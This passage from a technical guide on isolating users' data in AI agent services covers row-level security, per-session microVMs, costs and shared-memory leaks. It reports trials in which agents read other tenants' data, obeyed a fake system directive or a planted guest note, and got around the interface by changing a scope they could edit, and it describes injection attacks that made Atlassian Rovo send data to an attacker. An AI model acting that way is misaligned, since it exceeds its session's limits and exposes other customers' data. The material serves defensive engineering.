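With the argument, agents tried to read the second hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials. All 26 attempts succeeded, which was certain in advance because the server's code returns data for any hotel the user may see. The main finding is how often the agents tried, which depended entirely on the model. GPT-5.6 declined in every trial, while the other models tried every time.

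Whether these 26 cases are leaks is debatable. The user had permission to access both hotels and asked for the comparison, and Dana would be annoyed if her agent refused a similar request. Baig and colleagues reply that software cannot tell from a request's wording whether a comparison is legitimate, so the question is one of authority. That seems right, but it means the trials tested a limit on the session, and no agent exceeded the user's own permissions.

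The prompt rule did better than one might expect, but only 18 of the 33 trials are evidence of its effect. The other 15 used GPT-5.6, which had declined without the rule. In the 18 trials with Claude, the rule cut the rate from 18 of 18 to none, though the 95% confidence interval for the rate with the rule extends to about 18%. A prompt rule takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth having as an extra precaution.

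Other trials attacked the version with the argument openly, using either a user message that posed as a privileged system directive or a guest's note in the hotel data that contained the instruction. These attacks worked in 46 of 132 trials. GPT-5.4 mini followed the false directive in all 18 trials and the guest's note in none of 18. Gemini followed the directive in all 18 and the note in 9 of 18. Claude and GPT-5.6 followed neither. A service could therefore become much more or less exposed when it changes models or its provider releases a new version, even if its own code stays the same.

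The same attacks failed in all 108 trials that used the prompt rule or removed the argument. But those trials tested only Claude and GPT-5.6, which had both already resisted the attacks with the argument in place, so the result adds little to the case for removing it. The stronger reason to remove the argument is that the tool then has no way to express the request.

Agents bypassed the interface in 12 of the 56 trials with an ordinary request and no hotel argument. They could do this because the test stored the scope where they could change it. Signing the scope addresses this weakness.

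### Row-level security in a short example

A token fixes the firm for a call, but the tool's query must still use it. Row-level security does this in the database, by adding a permission condition to every query so that forbidden rows never come back. Suppose the `invoices` table has three rows:

| id | firm_id | supplier_id | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 | 31 | 900 | overdue |
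| 2 | 217 | 32 | 450 | paid |
| 3 | 218 | 31 | 7,200 | overdue |

In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a developer turns the feature on and writes a policy:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY one_firm ON invoices
  USING (firm_id = current_setting('app.firm_id')::int);
```

For each request, the tool server copies the firm number from the verified token into `app.firm_id` and then runs the tool's query:

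```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.firm_id = '217';
SELECT id, amount FROM invoices WHERE status = 'overdue';
COMMIT;
```

The query does not mention a firm, so it would return invoices 1 and 3 without the policy, but the policy limits the result to invoice 1. If the server never sets `app.firm_id`, the query fails with an error. The same condition applies to changes, so the agent cannot add an invoice to firm 218 either.

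According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the policy does not apply to superusers, accounts with a special bypass attribute or, by default, the table's owner. An application that connects with the account that created its tables therefore gets every firm's rows, without any error. The tool server needs an ordinary account, and the developer can also make the policy apply to the owner.

Policies normally combine with OR, so a row is visible if any of them allows it. If a developer adds a policy that lets support staff read invoices and forgets to limit it to their accounts, every support agent will be able to read every firm's invoices. PostgreSQL also has restrictive policies, which a row must satisfy even if other policies allow it, and the firm limit is a good use for one.

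Checks for unique values and for references between tables ignore row-level security. If invoice numbers had to be unique across the service, Dana's agent could try to add number 5001 and learn from the error that another firm already had it. Requiring numbers to be unique only within each firm prevents this leak.

### Joined tables

A policy on `invoices` does not protect other tables. Suppose all firms share one register of suppliers. Firm 218 added supplier 31, Hale Paper, with the mobile number of its own contact there. Firm 217 later bought from Hale Paper too, and its invoice points to the same record. Dana's agent calls a tool that runs this query:

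```sql
SELECT i.id, i.amount, s.name, s.phone
FROM invoices i
LEFT JOIN suppliers s ON s.id = i.supplier_id
WHERE i.status = 'overdue';
```

The database correctly returns only firm 217's invoice, but next to it is the phone number that firm 218 recorded.

Baig and colleagues audited a hotel database for this problem and found that about two fifths of the relationships between tables crossed from one tenant to another at least once. In the worst case, 15.72% of rows crossed because hotels shared a guest register. Every crossing record the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Another relationship from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, a difference a developer could hardly have guessed from the table names. The audit log didn't help either, because it had originally recorded only the first table in each query and left out the joined one.

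The fix is to filter `suppliers` by firm as well. Dana would then see the invoice with an empty name and phone number. If the query used a plain `JOIN`, which drops rows without a match, the invoice would disappear and her total would be 900 too low, with no warning. So either each firm needs its own supplier records, or the service needs to keep public facts such as the company's name in the shared table and move contacts and notes to a private one.

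Rows with no tenant cause a similar problem. In one large table in the hotel database, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant recorded, so the filter hid them from everybody. Hiding them is safe, but an agent that adds up such a table will report a total without warning that most of the data is missing.

### Pooled connections

Servers usually keep a pool of open database connections, because opening one takes time. The leak described earlier, in which Omar's request reuses a connection that still carries Dana's scope, can happen like this:

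1. Dana's request borrows a connection and runs `SET app.firm_id = '217'`. Without the word `LOCAL`, the setting lasts as long as the connection.
2. The request ends, and the connection returns to the pool.
3. Omar's request borrows the same connection, and a mistake in the code skips the step that sets his firm.
4. The database compares each row with 217 and returns the invoices of Dana's client to Omar.

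`SET LOCAL` prevents the leak in PostgreSQL because the setting ends with the transaction. If Omar's request then doesn't set a firm, its query returns an error.

The hotel service runs on MySQL, where a session variable holds the scope and has no such automatic end. Baig and colleagues avoided the problem by opening a new connection for every request instead of pooling connections. They had assumed this would add negligible time, but the measured median was 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a representative query. Connecting and signing in took roughly 512 milliseconds, and setting the scope and a time limit took the remaining 126. The connection ran through a private network link to a distant copy of the database, so the delay would be much shorter for a server next to its database.

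They now think a connection pool is the better design, provided the server resets the scope each time it hands out a connection. They have not built it because a mistake in the reset would cause the leak they wanted to avoid. On their network, a pool would save most of the 512 milliseconds, but each request would still need its scope set.

### When the model writes the query

Some agents write their own database queries, so they can answer questions that no ready-made tool covers. Developers can put the access rules in the prompt, but Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, found that this does not reliably prevent forbidden queries. They added user roles and permissions to three existing sets of test questions, producing 21,502 cases across 53 databases. Many systems that scored well with unrestricted access did much worse once the rules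 applied, especially those built on open-weight models. Sometimes a model followed the rules in its reasoning but then wrote a query that broke them. Training on examples helped only a little.

Fei and colleagues want the database to keep enforcing the rules, but they point out that a blocked query leaves the user without an answer, even when a permitted query would have worked. It therefore makes sense to also give the model the rules, or only the part of the database's structure that the user may see, so that fewer of its queries fail.

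PAR Technology's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* describes a production system for more than 300 restaurant businesses. Application code first writes subqueries that contain only the rows the user may see, with a filter on each table. The model then gets the columns of those subqueries and writes the rest. For the bookkeeping service, the combined query might be:

```sql
-- Application code writes this part
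WITH my_invoices AS (
  SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE firm_id = 217
)
-- The model writes this part
SELECT supplier_id, SUM(amount)
FROM my_invoices
GROUP BY supplier_id;
```

If a user tells the model to fetch another firm's figures, `my_invoices` does not contain them. PAR Technology also argues that even a fully manipulated model cannot reach the original tables, because it has never seen their names. That argument is weaker, because a model could easily guess a name like `invoices`, and the query would then succeed unless the database account lacked permission to read the table directly. The subqueries help the model write correct queries, but the account's permissions have to block access to other firms' data.

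The PostgreSQL policy described earlier has a related weakness, because `app.firm_id` is an ordinary setting that any query can change by calling `set_config`. This is harmless while developers write all the queries, but a model that writes its own could change the setting to firm 218. Baig and colleagues note the same problem with MySQL's session variables. In SQL Server, the application can make the scope read-only for as long as the connection lasts. In PostgreSQL, the service can create a separate database login for each firm and write the policy against `current_user`, the name of the login in use. The 400 logins would need separate connections, which would make connection pooling less efficient.

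### Enforcement in the database or in application code

Not every team is allowed to change its database, so Baig and colleagues designed two versions of the filter. The stronger version is in the database itself. MySQL has no built-in row-level security, so they use views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. The tool server's account can read the filtered views but not the underlying tables.

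The weaker version puts the filter in one application module. Developers describe the data they want, and the module writes the query and always limits it to the user's tenants. If a developer passes the module a handwritten query, the program stops with an error. If the user has no tenants, the module adds a condition that is always false, because leaving the condition out would return every tenant's data.

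| | Filter in the database | Filter in one application module |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the database | A view or policy for each table | None |
| A developer forgets the filter | The database still applies it | The module adds it or the program stops |
| Code connects without using the module | The database refuses to read the tables | The code can read every tenant's rows |

The database version also gave faster results, though the reason has more to do with indexes than with security. An index lets a database jump straight to one tenant's rows. It works well when the query has a condition like `firm_id = 217`. A user with several tenants needs a list, and the obvious way to test a list defeats the index:

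```sql
-- Tests every entry in the index
WHERE JSON_CONTAINS(@firms, CAST(firm_id AS JSON))

-- Looks up each firm in the index
JOIN JSON_TABLE(@firms, '$[*]' COLUMNS (f INT PATH '$')) AS allowed
  ON firm_id = allowed.f
```

The first form puts `firm_id` inside a function, so MySQL has to evaluate the function for every entry. The second turns the list into a small table and looks up its members one by one. With three tenants, both forms returned the same results, but the first took a median of 5,781 milliseconds and the second took 101, making it 57 times faster. The improvement requires an index on the tenant column, and about a fifth of the tables the tools used didn't have one.

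Baig and colleagues then varied the number of tenants in the user's scope:

| Tenants in scope | Application module, median ms | Query form for database views, median ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 | 186 |
| 3 | 444 | 383 |
| 10 | 1,065 | 892 |
| 15 | 10,005 | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 | 1,549 |

The application module's queries became more than nine times slower when the number of tenants rose from 10 to 15. The module also excludes deleted records, and the database had no index that covered both the tenant and the deletion mark. Above ten tenants, MySQL stopped using the tenant index and read a large part of the table through the index on the deletion mark. The lack of a combined index probably explains most of the module's ordinary overhead too, since the condition on deleted records added 346 of the extra 387 milliseconds with three tenants.

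Baig and colleagues conclude that the stronger version is also faster. That was true of their database, but adding the missing index might remove much of the difference in speed. They could not test this because they only had access to a read-only copy.

The study has other limits. It covers one company's system, that company employs three of the four researchers, and the copy of the database was serving live traffic during the measurements. The company's production service uses the application module. The database version blocked direct access to the tables when the researchers tried it on a local machine, but it had not gone into production.

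If Dana's token covers only one firm, the query doesn't need a list of firms. Its condition is `firm_id = 217`, which an ordinary index handles well. A query covering all twelve firms she is entitled to access would fall in the range where the hotel service slowed down. But a narrow scope does not guarantee a fast query, as the slow single-tenant result in the table shows, so developers should test the exact queries their module produces.

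### Redacting results

Even a query limited to the right firm can return more data than the task needs. The hotel service sends every tool result through one function that masks telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to the year. A developer who adds a tool does not have to remember this step, and no setting turns it off. In a test on 500 random records, Baig and colleagues found no unmasked telephone numbers or email addresses.

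The function leaves guests' names visible because a hotel manager needs them to see who is arriving today. It recognises personal data by column name, so it also masks a hotel's public switchboard number if the column is called `phone`. More seriously, it would leave a guest's phone number unmasked in a column called `notes`.

In the bookkeeping service, suppliers' bank details are the obvious data to withhold from the agent. Dana's agent does not need them to list overdue invoices, and injected text cannot make the agent reveal account numbers it never received. A tool that pays bills can read the details inside the tool server and return only a confirmation.

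### The Asana exposure

In 2025, a fault in a tool server run by Asana, a project management software company, may have exposed customers' data to other customers. Asana released the server on May 1 to let AI assistants read and change customers' projects and tasks through the Model Context Protocol. Asana's *MCP Server* page described it as an experimental beta tool in which users might encounter bugs.

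Asana says in its annual report to investors that a flaw in the feature may have made some customers' data accessible to other users of the feature. UpGuard (2025), a security company that published parts of Asana's notice to customers, reports that Asana found the bug on June 4 and took the server offline. The data at risk included projects, teams and tasks, within the limits of each user's permissions. Asana said it had not been hacked, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data.

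On its status page, as copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana described the interruption as maintenance on June 5 and first mentioned a bug on June 16, the day it notified customers. The server returned on June 17. SANS's *NewsBites* reports that Asana had reset all connections to the server, so users had to reconnect by hand. Asana also offered customers logs of their users' activity and asked them to delete any data that was not theirs.

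Asana blamed its own code but did not say publicly which check had failed, so outsiders cannot know whether a database filter would have stopped the exposure. A filter would have helped if a tool had omitted the customer from a query, but not if the server had attached the wrong customer to a request, because the database would then have filtered by the wrong customer.

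## Running a separate agent instance for each user

A database filter does not protect rows after it returns them. Once firm 217's invoices reach Dana's agent, they are in the program's memory and perhaps in its temporary files and logs. If the same program also serves Omar, a bug can show them to him. Running a separate agent instance for each user, in an isolated environment that the platform destroys after use, removes most of the places where users' data could mix.

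### An instance from sign-in to deletion

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime is a service for hosting agents. In its standard form it gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine built to start quickly. On a platform like this, Dana's session could run as follows:

1. Dana signs in at 9:00 and picks firm 217. The bookkeeping service's backend confirms that the firm is still her client, creates a random session ID and records that the ID belongs to her and to that firm.
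2. The platform starts a microVM from a read-only image of the agent's code. It contains no customer data yet.
3. The backend gets a delegated token for firm 217 and hands it to a credential proxy outside the microVM. It also attaches one storage folder, which holds only Dana's files for that firm.
4. The agent works on her question, sending its context to the shared model and its tool calls through the proxy.
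5. Application code saves the finished report. It takes the destination from the session record, so the model cannot choose another firm's folder.
6. Dana closes the session. The backend stops the microVM, discards the token and deletes the temporary files.

Users often leave without ending their sessions. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, AgentCore by default stops a microVM after 15 idle minutes or 8 hours in total, then clears its memory. If Dana goes into a meeting at 9:20, AgentCore stops her microVM by 9:35. When she asks another question at 10:30 under the same session ID, AgentCore starts a new microVM with none of the old one's data in memory.

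A session's files can remain after its microVM is destroyed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) describes a preview feature that keeps up to 1 GB of files per session until the session has been idle for 14 days, and blocks other sessions from accessing them. If firm 217 dismisses Dana during those two weeks, the service has to delete the stored files or refuse her old session ID.

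AWS's Lambda MicroVMs, launched in June 2026, can suspend an idle machine and later restore its memory and disk (AWS, *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*). The saved memory includes any token the agent held, which is another reason to keep tokens in the proxy.

These machines also start from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine on which the program is already running, so every user's machine begins with identical memory. If a developer's startup code loads a customer's record or opens a database connection before the snapshot, every user gets a copy of it. AWS warns that programs that generate unique values or open connections at startup may need changes. It is safest to load only code and public data before the snapshot and to attach everything personal afterwards.

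### What must be separate

| Part | Arrangement for Dana's instance | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Its own process in its own microVM | A variable still holds Omar's firm number |
| Files | A private temporary directory and one attached folder | The agent opens a spreadsheet from Omar's session |
| Environment variables | Set for this session, with no secrets | Generated code prints another user's token |
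| Network exits | Only the model, the tool server and the proxy | Injected text sends data out or contacts another instance |
| Cloud metadata | Blocked, or limited to a role with almost no permissions | Code obtains the host's credentials |
| Logs | The instance can add entries but not read them | The agent reads other users' prompts |

The instances can share the model endpoint because each request carries the context it needs, though the endpoint's caches need separate care. They can also share the agent's code if it is read-only. If Dana's instance could change a shared library, text injected into her session could alter the program that later runs for Omar.

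Small configuration errors can undo the separation of files. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describe a feature from November 2026 that connects an agent to a storage bucket. Each session gets its own folder only if the developer includes the session ID in the folder's path. With a fixed path, all sessions share one folder. Even with separate folders, the agent's credential may still allow access to the whole bucket, in which case the folders don't protect the files. In October AWS added session context keys, which let a single access policy restrict each session to its own data.

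Since June 30, 2026, AWS has required AgentCore agents to use version 2 of its microVM metadata service, which makes programs request a short-lived token before reading metadata. This stops some attacks that trick a web application into fetching the metadata address, but code already running inside the microVM can still read the metadata because it can request a token too.

### Containers, hardened containers and microVMs

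A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the operating system they share, especially the kernel, which controls memory, files and devices.

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares a kernel with the other containers on the machine. A flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container and reach all the others. Operators can reduce this risk by hardening the container, which means removing administrator rights and blocking system calls (requests to the kernel) that the agent does not need. Some also add software such as Google's gVisor, which handles most system calls itself so that few reach the shared kernel.

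Each microVM has its own kernel. AWS runs its microVMs on Firecracker, a small open-source program that creates virtual machines. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside one microVM still has to break through Firecracker or the host's virtualization layer to reach another one.

| Sandbox | Kernel | Typical start | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Shared | Seconds | Agents that run only the developers' own code |
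| Hardened container | Shared, with fewer ways to reach it | Seconds | Limited scripts, with a team to maintain the restrictions |
| MicroVM | Separate | From under a second to a few seconds | Code written by users or models |
| Full virtual machine | Separate | Minutes | Long jobs or special hardware |

Cui (2026) makes much the same comparison in *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs*. Lambda MicroVMs supply the machines, but the developer must track which machine belongs to which tenant and when to remove it, whereas AgentCore routes sessions and removes idle machines itself. The sandbox is equally strong on both, so AgentCore is probably the better choice for a small team because it leaves less tenant-tracking code to write.

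The strength of isolation can vary within a single product. AgentCore also has an option called Instances, which runs agents on rented servers in the customer's own account. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* explains that several agents can share one server, and that neither containers nor processes form a security boundary between them. Dana's and Omar's agents would need separate sessions to be isolated from each other, because each session gets its own server.

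### One instance per tenant, user, session or task

| One instance per | What can mix inside it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Data of colleagues with different rights | Omar's agent finds a file from the payroll manager's session |
| User | Data of every tenant the user works for | All twelve of Dana's clients share one environment |
| Session | Data from several tasks | Hidden text in one invoice influences the next task |
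| Task | Only that task's data | The next task starts clean |

An instance per user is nearly as good as one per session for Omar, who works at one firm. It is much worse for Dana, who works with several, because her agent could copy a figure from one client's spreadsheet into another client's report without an attack or a failed permission check. An instance per session keeps the clients' data apart if the backend ties each session to one firm. AWS recommends a different session ID for each user or conversation, but Dana could discuss two clients in one conversation, so the application has to start a new session when she switches firms.

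Running a separate instance for each task gives the cleanest separation. If an invoice with hidden instructions misleads the agent, the effect ends with that task unless the agent saved something. However, the system has to start instances and load earlier results more often. This approach suits a task such as reading a batch of suppliers' PDFs better than a follow-up question about a report already on the screen.

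### Start times and session limits

| AWS service | Published start time | When idle | Longest session |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore microVMs | About 2.9 s, or 0.25 s if started in advance | Stop after 15 minutes by default | 8 hours, then a new microVM |
| AgentCore Instances | No figure | Server bills until it stops | 14 days |
| Lambda MicroVMs | "Near-instant", with no figure | Can suspend with memory and disk intact | 8 hours |
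| Lambda functions | No figure | End after each request | 15 minutes |

The AgentCore times come from *Minimizing startup latency with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, by Angelino, Arzhanov and colleagues. In their April 2026 benchmark, the slowest 1% of starts took more than 4.9 seconds on demand and less than half a second from a warm pool of machines already running. AWS measured its own service. Large programs take longer to load.

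If Dana's session involves six tasks, starting a microVM for each adds about 17 seconds of waiting. Taking them from a warm pool cuts this to 1.5 seconds. Angelino and colleagues calculate that a service with 10 new sessions a second, which needs 3 seconds to prepare each replacement, can avoid slow starts with a pool of 40. About 30 replacements are in preparation at any moment, which leaves about ten ready. A simpler approach is to start the instance when the user opens the application, so that it is ready before she finishes typing.

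A machine in the pool must not contain any user's data, and it must never go back into the pool after use. Reusing it would save a few seconds but would leave one user's files and variables on the machine for the next user, which separate instances are meant to prevent.

### The monthly cost for 10,000 users

Suppose the bookkeeping service has 10,000 users, of whom 300 are active at any moment. Each instance uses 1 GB of memory. While active, it keeps one processor core busy 10% of the time and spends the rest waiting for the model or a tool, the same share as in an example from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*. In December 2026, AgentCore's standard rates on Arm processors were $0.0169 for a gigabyte of memory for an hour and $0.1276 for an hour of one core. With \(N\) instances running through a month of 730 hours, the cost is

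$$C = 730 \times (N \times 0.0169 + 300 \times 0.1 \times 0.1276)$$

The arrangements differ in memory cost but not in processor cost, because AgentCore does not charge for a core while the agent waits. AgentCore's newer version reclaims unused memory after two minutes but bills for at least 128 MB, so the table gives the cost at both extremes.

| Arrangement | Instances running | Idle instances shrink to 128 MB | Idle instances keep 1 GB |
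|---|---|---|---|
| Always on, one per user | 10,000 | $21,500 | $126,200 |
| On demand, stopped after 15 idle minutes | 750 | $7,200 | $12,000 |
| On demand, stopped when the user finishes | 300 | $6,500 | $6,500 |

The middle row is based on ten-minute sessions. Each microVM then spends more time idle before reaching its idle limit than it spends working, so 450 instances are idle while 300 are active. Stopping each session as soon as the user closes it could nearly halve the bill, and it also deletes the data sooner.

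Always-on instances cost between three and nineteen times as much as instances that stop promptly, and the 8-hour limit forces them to restart three times a day. AWS's discounted rate would increase the cost because it charges for at least a quarter of a core and 1 GB until the session ends, which comes to about $280,000 a month for 10,000 instances.

Isolation on demand costs about 65 cents per user per month, assuming 300 active users day and night. This excludes charges for the model, storage and network traffic. If those users are active only during 176 office hours a month, the total monthly cost falls to about $1,600.

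### When users share a process

A process has one set of environment variables and one working directory. If code puts Dana's token in an environment variable and Omar's request starts in the same process before hers finishes, his tool call may use her token. Tests with one user at a time will not reveal this error because it occurs only when requests overlap, which happens rarely on a developer's laptop but constantly in a busy service.

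ChatGPT had a fault of this kind on March 20, 2023. In its own account of the outage, OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected its servers to a fast data store. The servers reused pooled connections, and on each one requests went out in one queue and replies came back in another. In terms of Dana and Omar, the leak worked like this:

1. Dana's request for her account details goes out on a connection.
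2. The server cancels the request before reading the reply, perhaps because she closed the page.
3. The connection returns to the pool with her reply still in it.
4. Omar's request takes the same connection and receives Dana's details as its answer.

The leftover reply was often of the wrong type and caused an error, but when the type matched, the server accepted it. A change to OpenAI's servers that morning had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI also found that others may have been able to see payment-related information, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

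Unlike the reused connection in the database leak described earlier, which kept Dana's scope, this one kept her answer, so setting the scope again for Omar would not have helped. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it. Separate agent instances might not have prevented this leak either, because the web servers that list conversations and show account pages usually serve all users. Those servers need a check like OpenAI's.

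A flaw in MCP's official TypeScript toolkit (CVE-2026-25536, affecting versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3) created the same risk in tool servers. PolicyLayer's *MCP TypeScript SDK* explains that a developer could use one server object and one transport, the object that carries messages, for all clients. The transport did not keep the clients' state separate, so when two clients had requests open at once, one could receive the result of the other's tool call.

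If the bookkeeping service's tool server had this flaw, it could send Dana's rows to Omar's agent even if Dana's token was valid and the database returned the right rows. Running the agents in ten thousand separate microVMs would not prevent this if they all called that one server. Version 1.26.0 raises an error when code reuses these objects incorrectly. Until they can upgrade, developers should create a new server object and transport for each request, or for each session if the server keeps state between requests.

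PolicyLayer, which sells access controls for MCP, says that reusing one transport for several clients is a common mistake. Its evidence is a scan in which 36% of 560 servers had no authentication, but that figure is little help in estimating how many reused a transport. PolicyLayer sensibly advises anyone who did so to assume that data leaked and to search the logs for results that went to the wrong client.

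### Over-broad credentials and sandbox flaws

An isolated instance can still hold a credential that gives access to other tenants' data. HKU SPACE's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants*, a repost of an AWS article, describes a sample system for clinics in which each session has its own microVM. The agent exchanges its general role for a 15-minute credential labelled with the clinic and the user, and the database returns only rows that match the label.

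The rule for issuing that credential requires a clinic label but accepts any value. Normal code fills in the clinic from the user's sign-in, but an attacker who could run code with the agent's role could request a credential labelled with a different clinic. The path to the clinics' tools has a similar weakness. The gateway checks the user's token, then passes on a clinic name that the agent supplied in a separate header, and the tool trusts that name. A request could therefore carry a valid token from one clinic and the name of another. Having code outside the microVM take the clinic from the verified token would fix both problems.

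The sandbox itself may also have a flaw. Many microVMs normally run on one physical machine, so AWS's statement that microVM users share neither a kernel nor any resources is a little strong on resources. An attacker who broke through the virtualization layer could reach other customers' instances on the same machine. Such flaws are much rarer than mistakes in access rules, and installing updates promptly and using short-lived credentials limit the damage. A tenant with unusually sensitive data may want dedicated hardware.

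### Routing errors and the Rovo finding

Every platform must decide which instance receives a request. AgentCore uses the session ID in the request. AWS states that the platform checks the format of that ID but not whether it belongs to the caller. If the backend accepts session IDs from the browser, Omar can send Dana's ID and his question will go to her agent, which has access to her files and token.

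Long IDs are not enough. AgentCore requires at least 33 characters, but one of AWS's code examples meets this with a user number followed by a conversation number, which a stranger could guess. The example also suggests a random ID as an alternative, and that is better. But the backend should still look up the owner every time:

```python
def ask_agent(user, conversation_id, question):
    session = find_session(owner=user.id, conversation=conversation_id)
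    if session is None:
        raise PermissionError
    return invoke(session.runtime_id, question)
```

Here `user` comes from the verified sign-in, and the browser never receives `runtime_id`. If Omar sends the number of one of Dana's conversations, the search finds nothing under his name.

For sensitive systems, AWS recommends that each user or tenant call AgentCore through a separate cloud identity. But AWS says AgentCore checks permission for a deployed agent as a whole, not for each session. Two identities allowed to call the same deployment could still use each other's session IDs, so separate identities seem to help only if each tenant also has its own deployment. The cloud's audit log records the caller and session ID together, so an operator can search for sessions with two different callers.

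In September 2026, a report described a failure to isolate sessions in Rovo, the AI agent that Atlassian offers with Jira and Confluence. The report, OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026), reproduces a Reddit post with a link to a technical write-up. According to the post, simple misconfigurations allowed someone to discover and reach the sessions of other users and tenants, and then run code inside them. The finding was rated "critical".

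The boundary between running sessions failed. An attacker who runs code in Dana's session has her access without having to defeat the database filter or steal her password. The post does not name the wrong setting. It describes sessions that someone could discover and reach, which suggests that they were visible to one another over an internal network, though a routing error would also fit. The post does not mention any theft of customer data.

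Atlassian had told customers, in a post about a white paper on Rovo's security, that tenant isolation keeps their data from being exposed to other customers. OffSeq listed the repair status as unconfirmed, but its analysis is machine-written and dates from the day of the Reddit post. The Reddit account is therefore weak evidence of how serious the exposure was, but it gives operators a reason to test whether one instance can connect to another, because a platform can start a separate sandbox for every session and still leave the network between them open.

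### Injected text within the user's own rights

Two other reports about Rovo, from summer 2026, show a problem that perfect isolation would not have solved. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack in which injected text made Rovo send Jira tickets and Confluence documents to an attacker's server. The attack required no click from the victim and worked despite an organisation's limits on web search.

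The Hacker News (2026) describes a one-click attack that extracted a private key from Confluence. The finder received $6,000, and Atlassian deployed a fix on July 8. According to the article, Rovo follows the user's permissions, so the demonstrated risk was limited to data the signed-in victim could reach and did not extend to the whole tenant.

An attacker can steal a user's data even if that user's agent never leaves its own instance, as long as the agent has a way to send data out. Restricting the agent's network access to a short list of services helps, provided none of them will forward data to an address the model supplies. A tool that fetches any web page can leak data this way, because the agent can put stolen text in the URL it requests.

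### When a shared process is good enough

A shared process is cheaper, responds faster and is easier to run. In the example of 10,000 users, the agents' own computation would use about 30 processor cores. Eight rented servers with 64 cores in total would be more than enough, and would cost about $1,700 a month at the server price in AWS's examples, compared with $6,500 for separate microVMs. Sharing saves about 48 cents per user per month, which is probably less than the service spends on the model.

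The speed and simplicity of a shared process may matter more than cost. Requests do not wait for a machine to start, and operators do not have to manage a pool of machines or maintain a table that maps sessions to machines. As the routing problem shows, that table can contain errors.

A shared process is reasonable when the agent can only call a fixed set of tools that the developers wrote, each call carries the user's own narrowly scoped token, and the process keeps nothing about a user between requests. An agent that lists overdue invoices meets these conditions. Injected text can affect which tools the agent calls, but it can't make the agent read the process's memory, because no tool does that. The developers still have to make sure that no shared variable or connection exposes one user's data to another, and the ChatGPT leak shows that a bug in a third-party library can do so.

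The argument fails once the agent can run commands or code, because a program the model wrote for Dana could then read everything in the process, including Omar's invoices and every token in memory. It also fails if users can upload their own plug-ins.

Many services can combine the two designs by running the agent's main loop in a shared process and only the generated code in a sandbox. If Dana asks for a chart of late payments, application code copies firm 217's figures into a new sandbox, runs the model's program there and retrieves the image. In AWS's pricing example, 30,000 two-minute runs of this kind cost $109 a month. The sandbox needs no token or network access, so even a malicious program could read only the figures for the chart and could not send them anywhere.

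## Memory shared between users

Destroying an agent instance at the end of a session also destroys what the agent learned. Many services therefore save notes in long-term memory, a store outside the instance that later sessions can search. A single store for all users' notes connects users whose instances, tokens and database rows are otherwise separate.

### How a note gets from Dana to Omar

Suppose firm 217 gives its customers 15 extra days to pay, so Dana tells her agent to count an invoice as overdue only 15 days after its due date. With a shared store, her instruction can reach Omar like this:

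1. At the end of the session, a language model condenses the conversation into notes. One of them reads "Invoices are overdue 15 days after the due date" and leaves out that this applies only to firm 217.
2. A background job merges the note with similar ones to save space and drops the record of who wrote them.
3. A week later, Omar asks for his firm's overdue invoices. Application code searches the store for notes that resemble his question and finds the merged one.
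4. The code adds the note to his agent's context, and the agent omits every invoice that is less than 15 days late.

Omar's token and the database filter both work correctly here, but neither covers the notes. Saved notes can also express a claim more confidently than the user did, as sometimes happened in a test described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026).

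A shared note can disclose information, as when Omar learns firm 217's payment terms. It can lead an agent to behave in a way that is wrong for the current user, as with the missing invoices above. If it contains a password, an agent may use it to act in someone else's account. A defence against one of these harms may not prevent another. Removing every trace of firm 217 from Dana's note would protect the firm's privacy but would not correct Omar's list.

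### Disclosure

In *MemLeak*, Mudgal and colleagues (2026) used synthetic users to study disclosure. According to Lin and colleagues, the study traced the disclosure to searches of a pooled store that returned other users' entries. Any one of three measures could block it: dividing the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking each entry's owner before it reaches the model.

A single measure is enough only if it covers every route to the notes, and real products have missed some routes. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that AgentMemory failed a test of isolation between users, and that a later bug report described a shared search function that did not filter by agent. The faulty lookup by ID described earlier, from *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, identified the requesting agent but then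 ignored the result. After the fix, none of 36 forbidden requests succeeded.

A bad default can expose one user's data to another. Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications, had a default conversation ID in its chat memory that could do this unless the developer replaced it, according to *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws. It is safer for the program to stop with an error when the ID is missing.

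A malicious user can also try to extract other users' notes. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates prompts that extract private records from the memories of two agents, without access to the agents' internals.

### Wrong behaviour learned from someone else

In *No Attacker Needed* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues measured what happens when an agent applies one user's reasonable convention to another user's task. They used two systems with shared state. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records and saves each question and solution as an example for later. The other, a simulated Slack workspace, keeps all users' conversations in one history.

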